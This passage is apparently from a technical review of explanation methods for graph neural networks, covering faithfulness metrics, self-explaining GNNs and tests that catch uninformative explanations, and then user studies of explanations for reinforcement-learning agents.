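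A perfect faithfulness score isn't always a sensible goal either. Some GNNs are injective, meaning that they never map different inputs to the same internal state. This property lets a GIN distinguish as many graphs as it does, but it also means that any change to the graph can affect the output at least slightly. Azzolin and colleagues prove that the only strictly faithful explanation of a graph's label is therefore the entire graph. For a node's label, it is everything the network's layers can reach from that node. These explanations would be the same regardless of the network's learned weights, so a useful explanation of an injective GNN has to give up some faithfulness.

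### Deleting an edge or silencing its message

Di Mauro and colleagues point out that even "remove this edge" can mean two things. A program can delete the edge from the graph and recompute everything that depends on the graph's structure, or it can leave the edge in place and set its message to zero.

Suppose a node averages the states of three neighbours, which are 1, 3 and 5. Each message has a weight of 1/3, so the result is 3. Deleting the first two edges raises the remaining neighbour's weight to 1, and the result becomes 5. Setting the first two messages to zero instead leaves that weight at 1/3, and the result becomes about 1.67. The same two edges therefore seem to lower the result in the first test and raise it in the second.

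Attention has a similar effect. In the earlier GAT example, the weights were 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, and the result was 4.1. Silencing the most important neighbour keeps the other three weights at 0.1 and gives 0.6. Deleting it raises them to 1/3 each, which gives 2.

The two operations always agree if a network meets two conditions: a message of zero doesn't change the combined result, and the weight of a message doesn't depend on which other edges exist. A GIN meets both because it adds up the states of each node's neighbours. A GCN and a GAT fail the second condition, and a network that takes a plain average fails the first because the zeros still count in the denominator.

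The choice between silencing messages and deleting edges also arises when computing an explanation, because many explainers mask edges to do so. The usual software for GNNExplainer weakens messages after the network has computed their weights, which is a form of silencing, but someone may then test the explanation by deleting edges.

To measure how much this matters, Di Mauro and colleagues used Integrated Gradients to rank edges in two ways. They gave each edge a variable from 0 to 1 and applied it either before the network computes edge weights, which imitates deletion, or after, which imitates silencing. They then tested each ranking by both deleting and silencing the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of edges. They scored each ranking by the area under the curve of the drop in the predicted class's logit.

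The experiment covered nine datasets, four artificial and five real, and networks with two to five layers. For each combination of dataset and architecture, the researchers trained 40 networks and explained up to 50 test graphs per network. The GINs served as a control. In all nine GIN combinations, deletion and silencing gave the same logit to within 0.00001, as the theory predicts.

Eleven combinations were usable for GCNs and GATv2 (a later version of the GAT), and the table shows five of them. The researchers excluded the toxicity dataset Tox21 because the networks trained on it gave nearly the same answer for every molecule.

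| Dataset and network | Lead of the deletion-based ranking, tested by deletion | Lead of the silencing-based ranking, tested by silencing | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several planted shapes, GCN | 1.49 | 1.63 | 3.12 |
| Mutagenicity, GCN | 0.89 | 0.22 | 1.11 |
| Mutagenicity, GATv2 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Distance between houses, GCN | −0.11 | 1.24 | 1.13 |
| House or ring, GCN | −0.55 | 0.29 | −0.26 |

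If the choice of test did not affect the comparison, one ranking's lead would equal the other's deficit and the sum would be zero. The sum was reliably positive in 10 of the 11 combinations. In nine of them, each ranking did better on the test that matched the way it was built. The effect can be large. A lead of 1.49 means that removing the ranking's top edges lowered the logit by about 3 more than removing the other ranking's, averaged over the range from 0 to 50%. The exception was the house-or-ring dataset, where the effect changed direction with the number of layers.

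When two explainers are compared on a GCN or a GAT, one may score higher because its method happens to match the test. The evidence is strongest for Integrated Gradients, where the researchers could change one setting and nothing else. When they built two versions of GNNExplainer, each version beat the other on its own test in only four of the 11 combinations, and repeated runs on the same graph often gave very different rankings. Even so, the score of the usual GNNExplainer ranking changed with the operation in seven combinations.

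Software usually treats a bond as two directed edges, one in each direction, so removing one leaves half the bond in place. When the researchers treated each bond as a single unit, all 11 combinations showed the effect, including on the house-or-ring dataset. Replacing the logit with the probability, or with the predicted class's margin over the others, also changed the result for a few datasets.

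Di Mauro and colleagues don't recommend one operation over the other. Deletion fits questions about the graph, such as what the GNN would predict if two people weren't connected, but it can create impossible molecules. Silencing fits questions about the computation, such as how much a message contributes, but it can produce internal states that never occurred in training. Their results are limited because all three GATv2 combinations use molecular datasets, and a larger area shows only that the output is sensitive to the removed edges.

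### Simple gradients in a large benchmark

Nerini and colleagues compared eight explainers on ten tasks, one about nodes and one about edges for each of five datasets, and generated about two million explanations. Some tasks require predicting numbers and others classes. Their main measure of faithfulness, pertinence, compares an explanation's ranking of the edges with a random ranking. A program removes edges one at a time in each order and counts how often the explanation's order has lowered the output further.

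Suppose the output after one, two, three and four edge removals is 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 in the explanation's order, and 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5 in a random order. The explanation's order gives a lower output at three of the four steps, so its pertinence is 0.75. The program repeats this with many random orders and averages the results. It stops removing edges when the prediction changes, or after 100 removals. For node features, it replaces values with those from a typical node of another class.

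The table shows the results for node classification. The last column gives the average number of edges the program removed before the prediction changed.

| Explainer | Pertinence, features | Pertinence, edges | Edges removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.94 | 0.87 | 37.0 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.94 | 0.86 | 38.4 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.61 | 0.84 | 39.6 |
| Deconvolution | 0.58 | 0.84 | 39.6 |
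| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.87 | 0.75 | 43.1 |
| Plain gradient | 0.61 | 0.68 | 42.1 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.90 | 0.54 | 42.8 |
| GraphMask | 0.52 | 0.43 | 61.4 |

Input×Gradient, which takes about a hundredth of a second, matched or beat both methods designed for graphs. GNNExplainer did well on features, but its edge score of 0.54 was barely above the random baseline of 0.5. The methods differ much less clearly in the last column, where GNNExplainer needed only about four more removals than Input×Gradient, and both averages varied by about 23 across datasets and networks.

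Nerini and colleagues suggest that gradient methods perform better because they have direct access to the network's weights. This doesn't quite explain GNNExplainer's result, since GNNExplainer also uses the network's gradients to adjust its mask. A likelier reason is that pertinence is higher when the most influential edges are ranked first, whereas GNNExplainer's mask mainly separates edges to keep from edges to drop and can give a strong edge and a weak one the same value.

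The tasks may also favour gradients. None of them involves labelling a whole graph, a task on which He, Mishne and colleagues found edge gradients much less consistent. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about molecules, where combinations of bonds often matter. It also tests edges by deleting them on GCNs and GATs, the two architectures for which silencing might have produced a different ranking.

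Ties count as failures, so the baseline of 0.5 is too high for tasks where removing an edge often has no effect and the two orders often tie. If they tied at half the steps, a random order would average only 0.25, so GraphMask could score 0.43 without doing worse than chance. Ties alone seem unlikely to explain the gap between GNNExplainer and Input×Gradient, because both explained the same predictions.

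The comparison also leaves out several of the best-known graph methods. Nerini and colleagues included only explainers that handle all the tasks, score both features and edges, and have an open-source licence, which excluded PGExplainer, SubgraphX and GNN-LRP. Their own software is proprietary, so other researchers can't easily rerun the benchmark or add the missing methods.

### Do explanations help a new network generalise?

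Zhang and colleagues propose a different kind of test. If an explanation identifies the real cause of a label, they argue, a network that concentrates on this part should cope better with unfamiliar graphs. They train a new GNN with a penalty for being sensitive to nodes outside the explanation, then test it on graphs that differ from the training data, for example in molecular weight. The Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS) is the percentage improvement over a GNN trained without the penalty:

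$$\text{EGS} = 100 \times \frac{A_{\text{guided}} - A_{\text{plain}}}{A_{\text{plain}}}$$

If accuracy on the unfamiliar graphs rises from 0.80 to 0.84, the score is 5.

The study trained 11,200 models on two artificial and two molecular datasets. Using the planted or expert-annotated patterns as explanations improved GATs in every listed split, by between 0.01% and 10.58%. The results were less consistent for other architectures, and GINs got worse in two splits of one molecular dataset. These results partly support the idea that a correct explanation helps a network generalise.

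The scores for actual explainers are harder to interpret. The program first reduces an explainer's output to its most common connected pattern and marks every match in the data. On a dataset of planted triangles, this pattern was often just a path of three nodes, which occurs almost everywhere. The program then marked every node as important, so there was nothing to penalize and many explainers scored exactly zero. Zhang and colleagues also report only the best result among the test splits, so small positive scores may be due to luck. For example, if the changes on three splits were −2, 0 and 3, the reported score would be 3.

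EGS is also not a direct measure of faithfulness. If a GNN has learned a shortcut, a faithful explanation will mark the shortcut, and a new network that concentrates on it will probably generalise badly. Input×Gradient, which did so well in the benchmark by Nerini and colleagues, had a negative EGS on two of the four molecular-weight splits of the mutagenicity data. It may have described those GNNs correctly but been a poor guide to what makes a molecule mutagenic.

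## Can a graph network be built to show its own reasons?

A self-explaining GNN selects a subgraph and predicts from it, so it doesn't need a post-hoc mask to identify which part of the graph mattered. Its weak point is the component that selects the subgraph. This component takes the entire graph as input, so it can compute the answer and then select a subgraph that merely encodes that answer.

### An extractor and a classifier

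Most self-explaining GNNs have two parts, which learn together. An extractor $e$ gives every node or edge a relevance score between 0 and 1, and the highest-scoring ones form the explanatory subgraph $R$. A classifier $g$ then makes the prediction from this subgraph:

$$f(G) = g(e(G)), \qquad e(G) = R \subseteq G$$

The extractor could keep the whole graph, so training has to favour small explanations. SMGNN does this most directly, by adding the average relevance score to the loss. A five-node explanation is then penalised five times as much as a one-node explanation of the same graph. A second penalty pushes the scores towards 0 or 1, as in GNNExplainer.

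GSAT, short for graph stochastic attention, treats each score $p$ as a probability. During training it keeps each edge at random with probability $p$, so an edge that the classifier can't do without needs a score close to 1. The penalty measures how far each score is from a preset value $r$:

$$p \log\frac{p}{r} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-r}$$

With $r = 0.7$, an edge score of 0.7 adds nothing to the loss, a score of 0.9 adds 0.12 and a score of 1 adds 0.36. This penalty limits how much information about the graph reaches the classifier, because every edge whose score differs from 0.7 adds to the loss. However, an edge with a score of 0.7 counts as irrelevant even though the classifier receives it in 70% of draws, so it is not strictly true that GSAT's classifier receives only the explanation.

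DIR keeps a fixed share $K$ of the graph as the explanation. To filter out coincidental correlations, it looks for an invariant subgraph, one that predicts the label equally well whatever the rest of the graph looks like. Someone has to choose $K$ in advance, although the right share may differ from graph to graph.

ProtGNN learns prototypes, or typical patterns, for each class and matches parts of the input to them. A user could then see that the model classified a molecule as toxic because part of it resembles a known toxic pattern. *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) criticises the amount of computation this requires, because ProtGNN finds the matching parts by Monte Carlo tree search during training.

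### The smallest subgraph with the same label

Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) introduced SMGNN in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* and worked out which explanations are favoured by penalties like those of SMGNN and GSAT. They assumed that the network is always right, that the extractor's scores are all-or-nothing, and that the classifier labels any graph correctly, including fragments. Under these assumptions, the loss is lowest exactly when every explanation is a "trivial explanation", the smallest subgraph that gets the same label as the whole graph.

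This is a good target if the label depends on whether a certain pattern is present. The smallest such subgraph is then the pattern itself, and adding back the rest of the graph can't change the label.

For other tasks, a trivial explanation can be uninformative. Suppose one classifier answers "yes" if a graph has at least one edge, and another answers "yes" if every node has an edge. Both answer "yes" for a triangle, and a single edge is a trivial explanation for both, so the explanation doesn't reveal which rule the network follows. The problem is worse for "no" answers. If a graph has three nodes and only two are connected, the second classifier answers "no" because of the isolated node, but any of the three nodes on its own is a trivial explanation.

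A prime implicant is a stricter kind of explanation. It must keep the same label no matter which other parts of the graph are added back, and it must contain nothing unnecessary. For the second classifier and the triangle, one edge fails this test because adding the third node without its edges leaves it isolated, but two edges pass. Finding a prime implicant requires checking the model on a huge number of subgraphs, and for a rule like "every node has an edge", the explanation grows with the graph.

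### A code made of irrelevant nodes

The assumption that the classifier labels fragments correctly is strong. The extractor and the classifier learn together, so they can develop a private code that gives fragments arbitrary meanings. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and how to Find them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a code can be an optimal solution.

Their example is an artificial dataset called RBGV. Each graph contains red and blue nodes connected at random, and it belongs to class 1 if it has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node without any edges. These two nodes are the same in every graph, so they can't help anyone predict the class. Now consider this network:

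$$e(G) = \begin{cases}\text{green} & \text{if red} \ge \text{blue}\\ \text{violet} & \text{if blue} > \text{red}\end{cases} \qquad g(R) = \begin{cases}0 & \text{if } R = \text{green}\\ 1 & \text{if } R = \text{violet}\end{cases}$$

Given a graph with 30 red and 45 blue nodes, the extractor counts them and selects the violet node. The classifier receives only that node and outputs class 1. The network always classifies correctly, but each explanation is a single node that has nothing to do with the count. A second network could swap the colours that signal the two classes, in both its extractor and its classifier, and be just as accurate while giving the opposite explanation for the same graph.

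The theorem generalises this example. It assumes that each graph has one definite label, that the extractor's scores take only two values (1 for selected nodes and a fixed low value for the others), and that an explanation can't be empty. It also requires an "anchor set" of nodes, one for each class, that all appear in every graph. Under these conditions, an extractor that selects the anchor node for the correct class and a classifier that translates that node back into the class can together reach the lowest possible expected loss.

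The proof is that the classification loss is zero because the predictions are perfect, and the size penalty is as low as possible because one node is the smallest explanation allowed. With the settings that Azzolin and colleagues used for GSAT on this dataset ($r = 0.3$ and a penalty weight of 0.1), the penalty is $0.1 \times \ln(1/0.3) = 0.12$ for one selected node and 9.27 for all 77 nodes of the graph above.

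The theorem covers GSAT, SMGNN and three related models (LRI, CAL and GMT-lin). It doesn't cover DIR, because DIR fixes the size of the explanation. An extended version of the theorem replaces the anchor nodes with small subgraphs that don't have to appear in every graph. In that version, the code does at least as well as the true pattern as long as the true pattern is at least as large as the subgraphs in the code. For example, if the real reason is a five-node house, SMGNN's size penalty for a one-node code is one-fifth of its penalty for the house.

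The theorem shows that a code is among the best solutions, but it doesn't show that training will find one. In RBGV, a single blue node would also be an optimal explanation for class 1, and it is at least one of the nodes the task is about. Using a code also requires the extractor to compute the label on its own, which it might not be able to do if it is much weaker than the classifier.

### Which tests catch a false explanation?

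Azzolin and colleagues found that someone who controls the training can hide what a self-explaining network relies on by making it give irrelevant explanations, usually with little or no loss of accuracy. Because researchers know these planted explanations are false, they can use them to test faithfulness metrics.

To compare metrics, they compute a rejection ratio, the share of explanations that a metric exposes as unfaithful:

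$$\text{RejRatio} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(G,R)\in D}\ \max_{G' \in \mathcal{I}}\ \mathbf{1}\big[f(G) \neq f(G')\big]$$

$D$ is the set of graphs with their explanations, and $\mathcal{I}$ contains the altered graphs that the metric allows. A metric such as Fid−, which changes everything outside the explanation, rejects the explanation if any altered graph gets a different prediction. A metric such as Fid+, which changes the explanation itself, rejects it if any altered graph gets the same prediction. Each metric could use up to 50 altered graphs per explanation.

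In the RBGV example, a metric can miss the code. If the explanation is the green node, computing Fid− means deleting everything else and running the network again. The graph now has no red or blue nodes, so their counts are tied, the extractor selects green again, and the prediction stays the same. Metrics that only delete edges can't detect the code either, because the label depends only on the nodes.

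The researchers therefore propose the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), which allows every graph between the explanation and the full graph:

$$\text{EST}(R,G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big)$$

Here $d$ measures the difference between two predictions. Keeping the green node and a single blue node is now a permitted change, and it flips the prediction. EST is similar to the prime implicant, which must also preserve the prediction under every such addition. In practice, the program tests only a sample of these graphs.

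The table gives the rejection ratios for planted explanations as ranges across GSAT, DIR and SMGNN. Suf is a metric computed by replacing the rest of the graph with part of another graph. The digits are handwritten numerals converted into graphs of image patches. Each sentence has an added comma and full stop that carry no information.

| Data | Fid− | Fid+ | Suf | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | 12–32% | 15–27% | 0–3% | 48–49% |
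| MUTAG (molecules) | 21–70% | 4–5% | 99% | 94–97% |
| Digits | 65–93% | 38–58% | 99% | 100% |
| Sentences | 8–51% | 9–44% | 7–14% | 49–62% |

Fid+ does worst on MUTAG, where the planted explanations mark hydrogen or carbon atoms. Deleting these atoms probably damages a molecule enough to change the prediction anyway, so the explanation looks necessary. Suf slightly beats EST on MUTAG but almost never rejects anything on RBGV. EST is the only one of the four that does reasonably well on every dataset.

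Even so, EST misses about half of the false explanations on RBGV. The limit of 50 tries is a likely reason. Suppose a graph has 60 red and 30 blue nodes, and the program keeps each node with probability one half. The chance that blue outnumbers red in at least one of 50 samples is about 3%. Azzolin and colleagues report that EST's rejection ratio rises to about 65% with a larger budget, while the other metrics stay at or below about 17%.

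A metric that rejected everything would get a perfect score in this table, so it also matters whether EST accepts good explanations. It may reject some of them, because a partial graph can be out of distribution. The researchers accept these false alarms in order to catch more false explanations.

### Do false explanations arise without an attacker?

The same study trained the three models in the ordinary way, without planting anything. The last column describes the examples that the researchers show.

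| Data and model | Accuracy | Rejected by EST | What the explanations show |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV, SMGNN | 98.9% | 86.8% | Green and violet nodes |
| RBGV, DIR | 98.0% | 70.2% | Green and violet nodes |
| Digits, SMGNN | 86.8% | 99.5% | Background |
| Digits, GSAT | 94.7% | 2.4% | The digit |
| MUTAG, GSAT | 80.6% | 64.5% | Single atoms, not functional groups |
| Sentences, DIR | 82.5% | 49.5% | Punctuation and common function words |
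| Sentences, SMGNN | 83.0% | 4.3% | Emotional words |
| Sentences, GSAT | 84.0% | 0.0% | The whole sentence |

So codes do arise by themselves, and they don't depend on the theorem's exact conditions, since the theorem doesn't cover DIR. GSAT's result on the digits also shows that EST doesn't reject everything. The last row shows that EST can't detect padding, because an explanation that includes the whole sentence leaves nothing to add and so always passes.

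These results don't establish how common the problem is in practice. The researchers tuned the models towards small explanations, and they made DIR keep only 1% of the nodes on RBGV instead of 50%, and 10% on the sentences instead of 60%. The risk seems greatest when a user asks for very short explanations, which is a problem because short explanations are the ones people can read.

### Feeding an explanation back in

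If a subgraph contains everything the network uses, running the network on that subgraph should produce the same explanation. Often it doesn't, and the second explanation drops some edges or adds others. Researchers call this self-inconsistency and measure it as the average difference between the scores in the two explanations. One response is to train the network to reproduce its own explanations.

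*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the effect to message passing. The extractor scores each edge from the states of the two nodes it connects. In the second run, the first explanation has already weakened many of the messages that produce these states, so the scores can change even though the network's weights are the same.

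Tai and colleagues suggest that the edges that matter most usually keep their scores because the network learns a stable signal for some edges, either "keep" or "drop", while the scores of the others depend on their surroundings. They tested this on SMGNN with the house-or-ring dataset by measuring how closely the change in an edge's score followed the changes around it. When the penalty on size was weak, the important edges hardly depended on their surroundings. As the penalty grew, they depended on them more, and accuracy fell from 95–97% to 93% and then to 81%. This fits the hypothesis, but it is a correlation on one artificial dataset.

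Their remedy, Self-Denoising, lowers the score of every edge that changed between the two runs:

$$\tilde{m} = \max\big(0,\ (1 - \eta\,|m_1 - m_2|)\,m_1\big)$$

Suppose an edge of the ring scores 0.70 in the first run and 0.68 in the second, while an irrelevant edge scores 0.80 and then 0.30. With $\eta = 1$, the new scores are 0.69 and 0.40, so the ring edge now correctly ranks higher. The method needs no retraining and adds about 4–6% to the computation. It doesn't reduce accuracy as long as the corrected scores are used only as the explanation. If the classifier also uses them, its prediction may change.

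Neither remedy guarantees a faithful explanation, because a code can be self-consistent. In the RBGV example, running the network on the green node alone returns the green node again. The violet node would fail this check, but only because of how the example treats ties. An extractor that returned whichever of the two nodes it found alone would pass every time. The check can therefore expose some bad explanations, but passing it is weak evidence that an explanation is good.

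### B-cos networks: no extractor at all

Another way to rule out a code is to do without the extractor. Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, build a network whose output is an exact sum of contributions from each feature of each node. They replace the usual layers with B-cos transforms, which depend on how well the input $x$ lines up with a weight vector $\hat{w}$ of length 1:

$$\text{output} = |c|^{B-1}\,(\hat{w}\cdot x)$$

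Here $c$ is the cosine of the angle between $\hat{w}$ and $x$, and $B$ is a setting, usually 2. For $x = (4, 3)$ and $\hat{w} = (0.8, 0.6)$, the vectors point the same way, so $c = 1$ and the output is 5, with 3.2 from the first feature and 1.8 from the second. If $\hat{w}$ is instead $(0.8, -0.6)$, then $\hat{w}\cdot x = 1.4$ and $c = 0.28$, so the output is only 0.39, with 0.90 from the first feature and −0.50 from the second. The network responds strongly only to inputs that resemble its weights, which makes the weights informative.

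For any given input, each transform multiplies by fixed numbers. A GNN that sums its messages, such as a GIN, can combine these multiplications into a single linear map from the node features to the output. One forward and one backward pass recover this map.

The contributions are guaranteed to add up exactly to the output, which is why Groß and colleagues call the explanations faithful by construction. But different sets of contributions can add up to the same output. For example, the product $x_1 x_2$ can be written as $x_1$ with a weight of $x_2$, or as $x_2$ with a weight of $x_1$. At $(2, 3)$, the first version gives all 6 units of credit to $x_1$ and the second gives them all to $x_2$. In a B-cos network the weights also depend on the input, so a node can influence the output by changing another node's weight, and its own contribution doesn't include this effect. The contributions therefore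 describe one computation correctly but don't predict how removing a node would change the output.

The cost in accuracy varies. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over five training runs.

| Data | Ordinary GIN | B-cos GIN | GSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCI1 (molecules) | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| MolHIV (molecules) | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| PATTERN (node labels) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Digits | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

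The losses are on the two molecular datasets, which are closest to the intended uses of such explanations. GSAT lost less there. Groß and colleagues couldn't reproduce GSAT's published accuracy on every dataset with their shared design, so its other figures may be too low.

B-cos explanations also matched annotated nodes much better than GSAT's. On molecules with a planted ring and two halogen atoms, the overlap was 0.96 for B-cos and 0.48 for GSAT, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers acknowledge that this overlap measures plausibility. The B-cos design works only for networks that add up their messages, and it gives no credit to edge features such as bond type.

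### Rules beside the subgraph, and patterns for a whole class

A subgraph is a poor way to express "more blue nodes than red". Azzolin and colleagues (2025) therefore add a second channel to a self-explaining GNN. This channel sums the features of all nodes and applies a linear model, which a person can read as a rule. A small network then combines the two channels and learns how much to rely on each.

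In a task with only red and blue nodes, the network relied on the rule channel alone and reached 100% accuracy. Switching off the subgraph channel made almost no difference, while switching off the rule channel reduced accuracy to chance (50%). When the label required both a ring and at least two red nodes, the network used both channels, and the rule channel learned the red-node condition.

On five real datasets, the extra channel changed the scores by at most about two points, mostly upwards. Results on unfamiliar graphs were more mixed. For SMGNN, accuracy rose from 85% to 100% on one set of red-and-blue graphs but fell from 62% to 43% on one set of graphs with planted patterns. The rule exactly describes its own channel. The subgraph channel's extractor still reads the whole graph, so it could use a code, although a code would be less useful if the rule already does the counting.

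Liu and colleagues want explanations that hold for a whole class. Their GraphOracle first collects small subgraphs from the training data by random walks. It then measures how similar each input graph $G$ is to each subgraph $S$, using the vectors $z$ that a GIN computes for them:

$$\psi(G, S) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|z_G - z_S\|^2}{2\theta^2}\right)$$

With $\theta = 1$, a distance of 1 gives a similarity of 0.61, and a distance of 3 gives 0.01. The network predicts the class from these similarities alone, and the weights of its last layer rank the subgraphs for each class. To test the ranking, the researchers mask the top subgraphs and check whether the predictions change. Masking ProtGNN's prototypes had little effect, so by this test they did not explain whole classes. GraphOracle's subgraphs did better. The researchers also report that GraphOracle still classifies well and trains up to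 12.76 times faster than earlier methods.

Every prediction passes through the list of similarities, but a high similarity doesn't mean that the molecule contains the subgraph, because two graphs can have similar vectors without sharing any recognisable part. If the network has several layers after the similarities, the earlier layers mix the similarities together, so a weight in the last layer no longer belongs to a single subgraph. Masking can show that a highly ranked subgraph affects the network's output, but not that the network detects the same pattern in it that a person sees.

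## Do these explanations help people understand a model?

Explanations have helped people in some experiments, mostly when they contained the information the task required. People are poor judges of whether an explanation has helped them, so a study's result depends heavily on what researchers ask them to do. Towers and colleagues cite a survey in which only 16 of 74 papers on explaining policies included a user study, about the same share as in Saulières's later count.

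| What people do | How researchers score it | What a good result can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the agent's next action | Run the agent | People may be relying on their knowledge of the game |
| Name the agent's goal | Compare with the reward used in training | The agent may have learned a different goal |
| Choose the better of two agents | Compare the agents' returns | People can pick the winner without knowing why it wins |
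| Correct a fault | Measure the corrected agent | The learning program may deserve the credit |
| Rate the explanation | Average the ratings | People may like an explanation that misleads them |

### Naming an agent's goal

Towers and colleagues recruited 100 people online to identify the goals of their four Ms. Pac-Man agents (eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life quickly). Participants saw a frame of the game with an explanation of the agent's decision and chose one of the four goals. They answered four questions with each of these explanations:

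- a video from the agent's training that starts from a similar frame
- a forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 steps, as a chart and in words
- a sentence describing the agent's next action
- a SARFA saliency map, which marks what matters for the chosen action

Guessing would get 25% right. In the table, "confident" combines the answers "confident" and "very confident", and "unconfident" combines the two lowest options.

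| Explanation | Correct | Share of answers that were confident | Correct when confident | Correct when unconfident | Rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training video | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 38% | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 35% | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 33% | 3.50 |
| SARFA map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 18% | 3.23 |

The video was the only explanation with which participants did clearly better than chance for every goal. Of the 100 participants, 44 got at least three of their four questions right with the video, compared with between five and nine with the other explanations and about five expected from guessing. Even with the video, accuracy ranged from 69.3% for the agent that hunted pills and ghosts to 40.5% for the one that ate dots. People often mistook the dot-eating agent for the one that hunted pills and ghosts.

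Most of the forecast's lead over chance came from one goal. The agent that tried to lose a life received a reward of −0.5 at every step, so it was the only one with negative rewards in its forecast, and people identified it about half the time. Their accuracy on the other three goals averaged about 30%. The description of the next action did best for the surviving agent, at 46.5%, but participants chose "survive" in 36% of all answers to this explanation, so part of that score reflects a preference for that answer.

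With SARFA, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. For example, people most often thought that the agent trying to lose a life wanted to eat dots. The maps may still have been accurate, because a map that marks a nearby ghost can't show whether the agent is trying to escape from it or run into it.

The study covers one game. The two best methods come from Towers's earlier work, and the description of the next action comes from a paper that Towers co-wrote, so SARFA is the only outside method. The task also favours explanations of the future, which SARFA was not designed to give.

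A more serious gap is that no participants simply watched the agent play. The training video shows the agent in action, so it may reveal the goal only in the way any recording of the agent would. Some participants also said the task or the explanations confused them, and the median participant finished the whole survey in about 14 minutes.

### Why ratings are weak evidence

Ranking the explanations by participants' opinions would have given a different order from ranking them by accuracy. Participants rated their understanding of the next-action description almost as highly as that of the video, but they were 24 percentage points less accurate with the description. The reward forecast got the lowest ratings for confidence, ease and understanding, but the second-highest accuracy.

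With the video, people tended to be more accurate when they felt confident, but with the next-action description they were slightly less accurate when they felt confident. This matters for debugging because a developer who confidently misreads an agent may stop looking for the fault. Towers and colleagues report that two earlier studies with other tasks also found poor performance alongside high confidence. Participants in the study by Septon and colleagues had to choose the better of two agents, and those in the study by Huber and colleagues had to pick the two rewards that most influenced an agent's choices.

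### Judging whether an update made the agent worse

*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) analysed the choices of 280 people who corrected an agent's moves in a small grid world. The agent collected coloured balls, some of which lowered its score, and had to avoid lava. After each round of corrections, a program chose the already trained policy that best matched the corrections. The new policy could be worse than the old one, and participants had to decide whether to keep it.

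Before deciding, one group watched both policies on the board they had just corrected. A second group watched them on a random board, and a third on the board where the policies' scores differed most. A control group saw no comparison and got every update automatically.

The researchers judged each update by the agent's average score on 18 boards. When an update lowered this average, people who had seen the board with the largest difference made the right choice 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for those who had seen the corrected board. People who had seen the corrected board were better at recognising improvements on that board (89.8% compared with 77.7%).

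The two groups' average satisfaction ratings, 4.90 and 4.98, were not significantly different, despite the large difference on harmful updates. People who saw the corrected board even rated it higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent. They may have been right, but it didn't help them much in judging whether the agent had become worse overall.

The program picks the most revealing board by scoring both policies with the true reward function, but a system that can do this could reject bad updates without asking anyone. A single extreme board can also mislead. If an update gains 1 point on each of 17 boards and loses 5 on the eighteenth, it is better by 0.67 points on average, but the board with the largest difference makes it look worse.

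### Predicting actions and plans

In the older kind of test, people predict an agent's next action. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), Iyer and colleagues showed people clips of Pac-Man with saliency maps of whole objects, and asked them to explain the behaviour and predict the next move. They also asked whether the maps belonged to the clip. Participants could match maps to clips, but this is a weak test of an explanation, because people could match a map that only outlined the objects on the screen.

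*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) compared explanations more directly. Anderson and colleagues divided 124 non-experts into four groups, who watched an agent make 14 decisions in a simple strategy game. One group saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars, one saw both, and one saw neither. The researchers then scored each person's mental model of how the agent worked. Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with neither.

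The result doesn't establish that combining the maps and bars is better than using either alone. That would require a significant difference between those groups, not just between each group and the control. It still seems plausible that the two work well together, because the maps show which objects matter and the bars show which rewards the agent expects.

Prediction scores are also hard to compare across games. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024) reanalyses data from this game and from another with 144 possible actions. A random guess in the second game is right 0.7% of the time, and someone who understands the agent fairly well could still miss the exact action.

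Questions about a team of agents are harder because the answer depends on several policies. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) presents a program that summarises what a team does when each robot has its own policy and sees only nearby squares. The program lists the tasks that each robot completed, draws an arrow from each task to that robot's next one, and merges tasks that robots did together. Suppose one robot does task A, another does task B, and then they do task C together. The summary shows that A and B both come before C, but does not specify the order of A and B.

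In their first study, 20 people answered questions such as whether one task must come before another. Participants got 4.25 of 6 right with this summary and 3.1 with a baseline that showed a separate flowchart for each robot. Of seven ratings, the summary scored significantly higher only on completeness, even though the researchers had told participants how accurate their answers were before asking for ratings.

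The second study, with 21 people, tested written answers to questions about when robots do a task, why they don't, and what they do next. Accuracy was significantly higher than with the baseline for all three kinds of question, and so were all seven ratings. Ratings can agree with performance, but the first study shows that they don't always.

Boggess and colleagues adapted both baselines from single-agent methods because they knew of no methods for this kind of robot team. The baselines leave out how the robots cooperate and which orderings are uncertain, and the questions depended partly on this information. The studies are good evidence that people can use the information when they have it, but weaker evidence for this way of presenting it.

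### Learning from a robot's mistakes

School pupils sometimes learn better by finding and correcting errors in worked examples. The thesis *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) used this method to teach people the policies of two simulated robots. All 39 participants watched the robots choose good routes and then took practice tests. One group predicted the route in a new grid, a second also explained its prediction, and a third explained and corrected a wrong route. The wrong routes were based on mistakes that people had often made in an earlier study.

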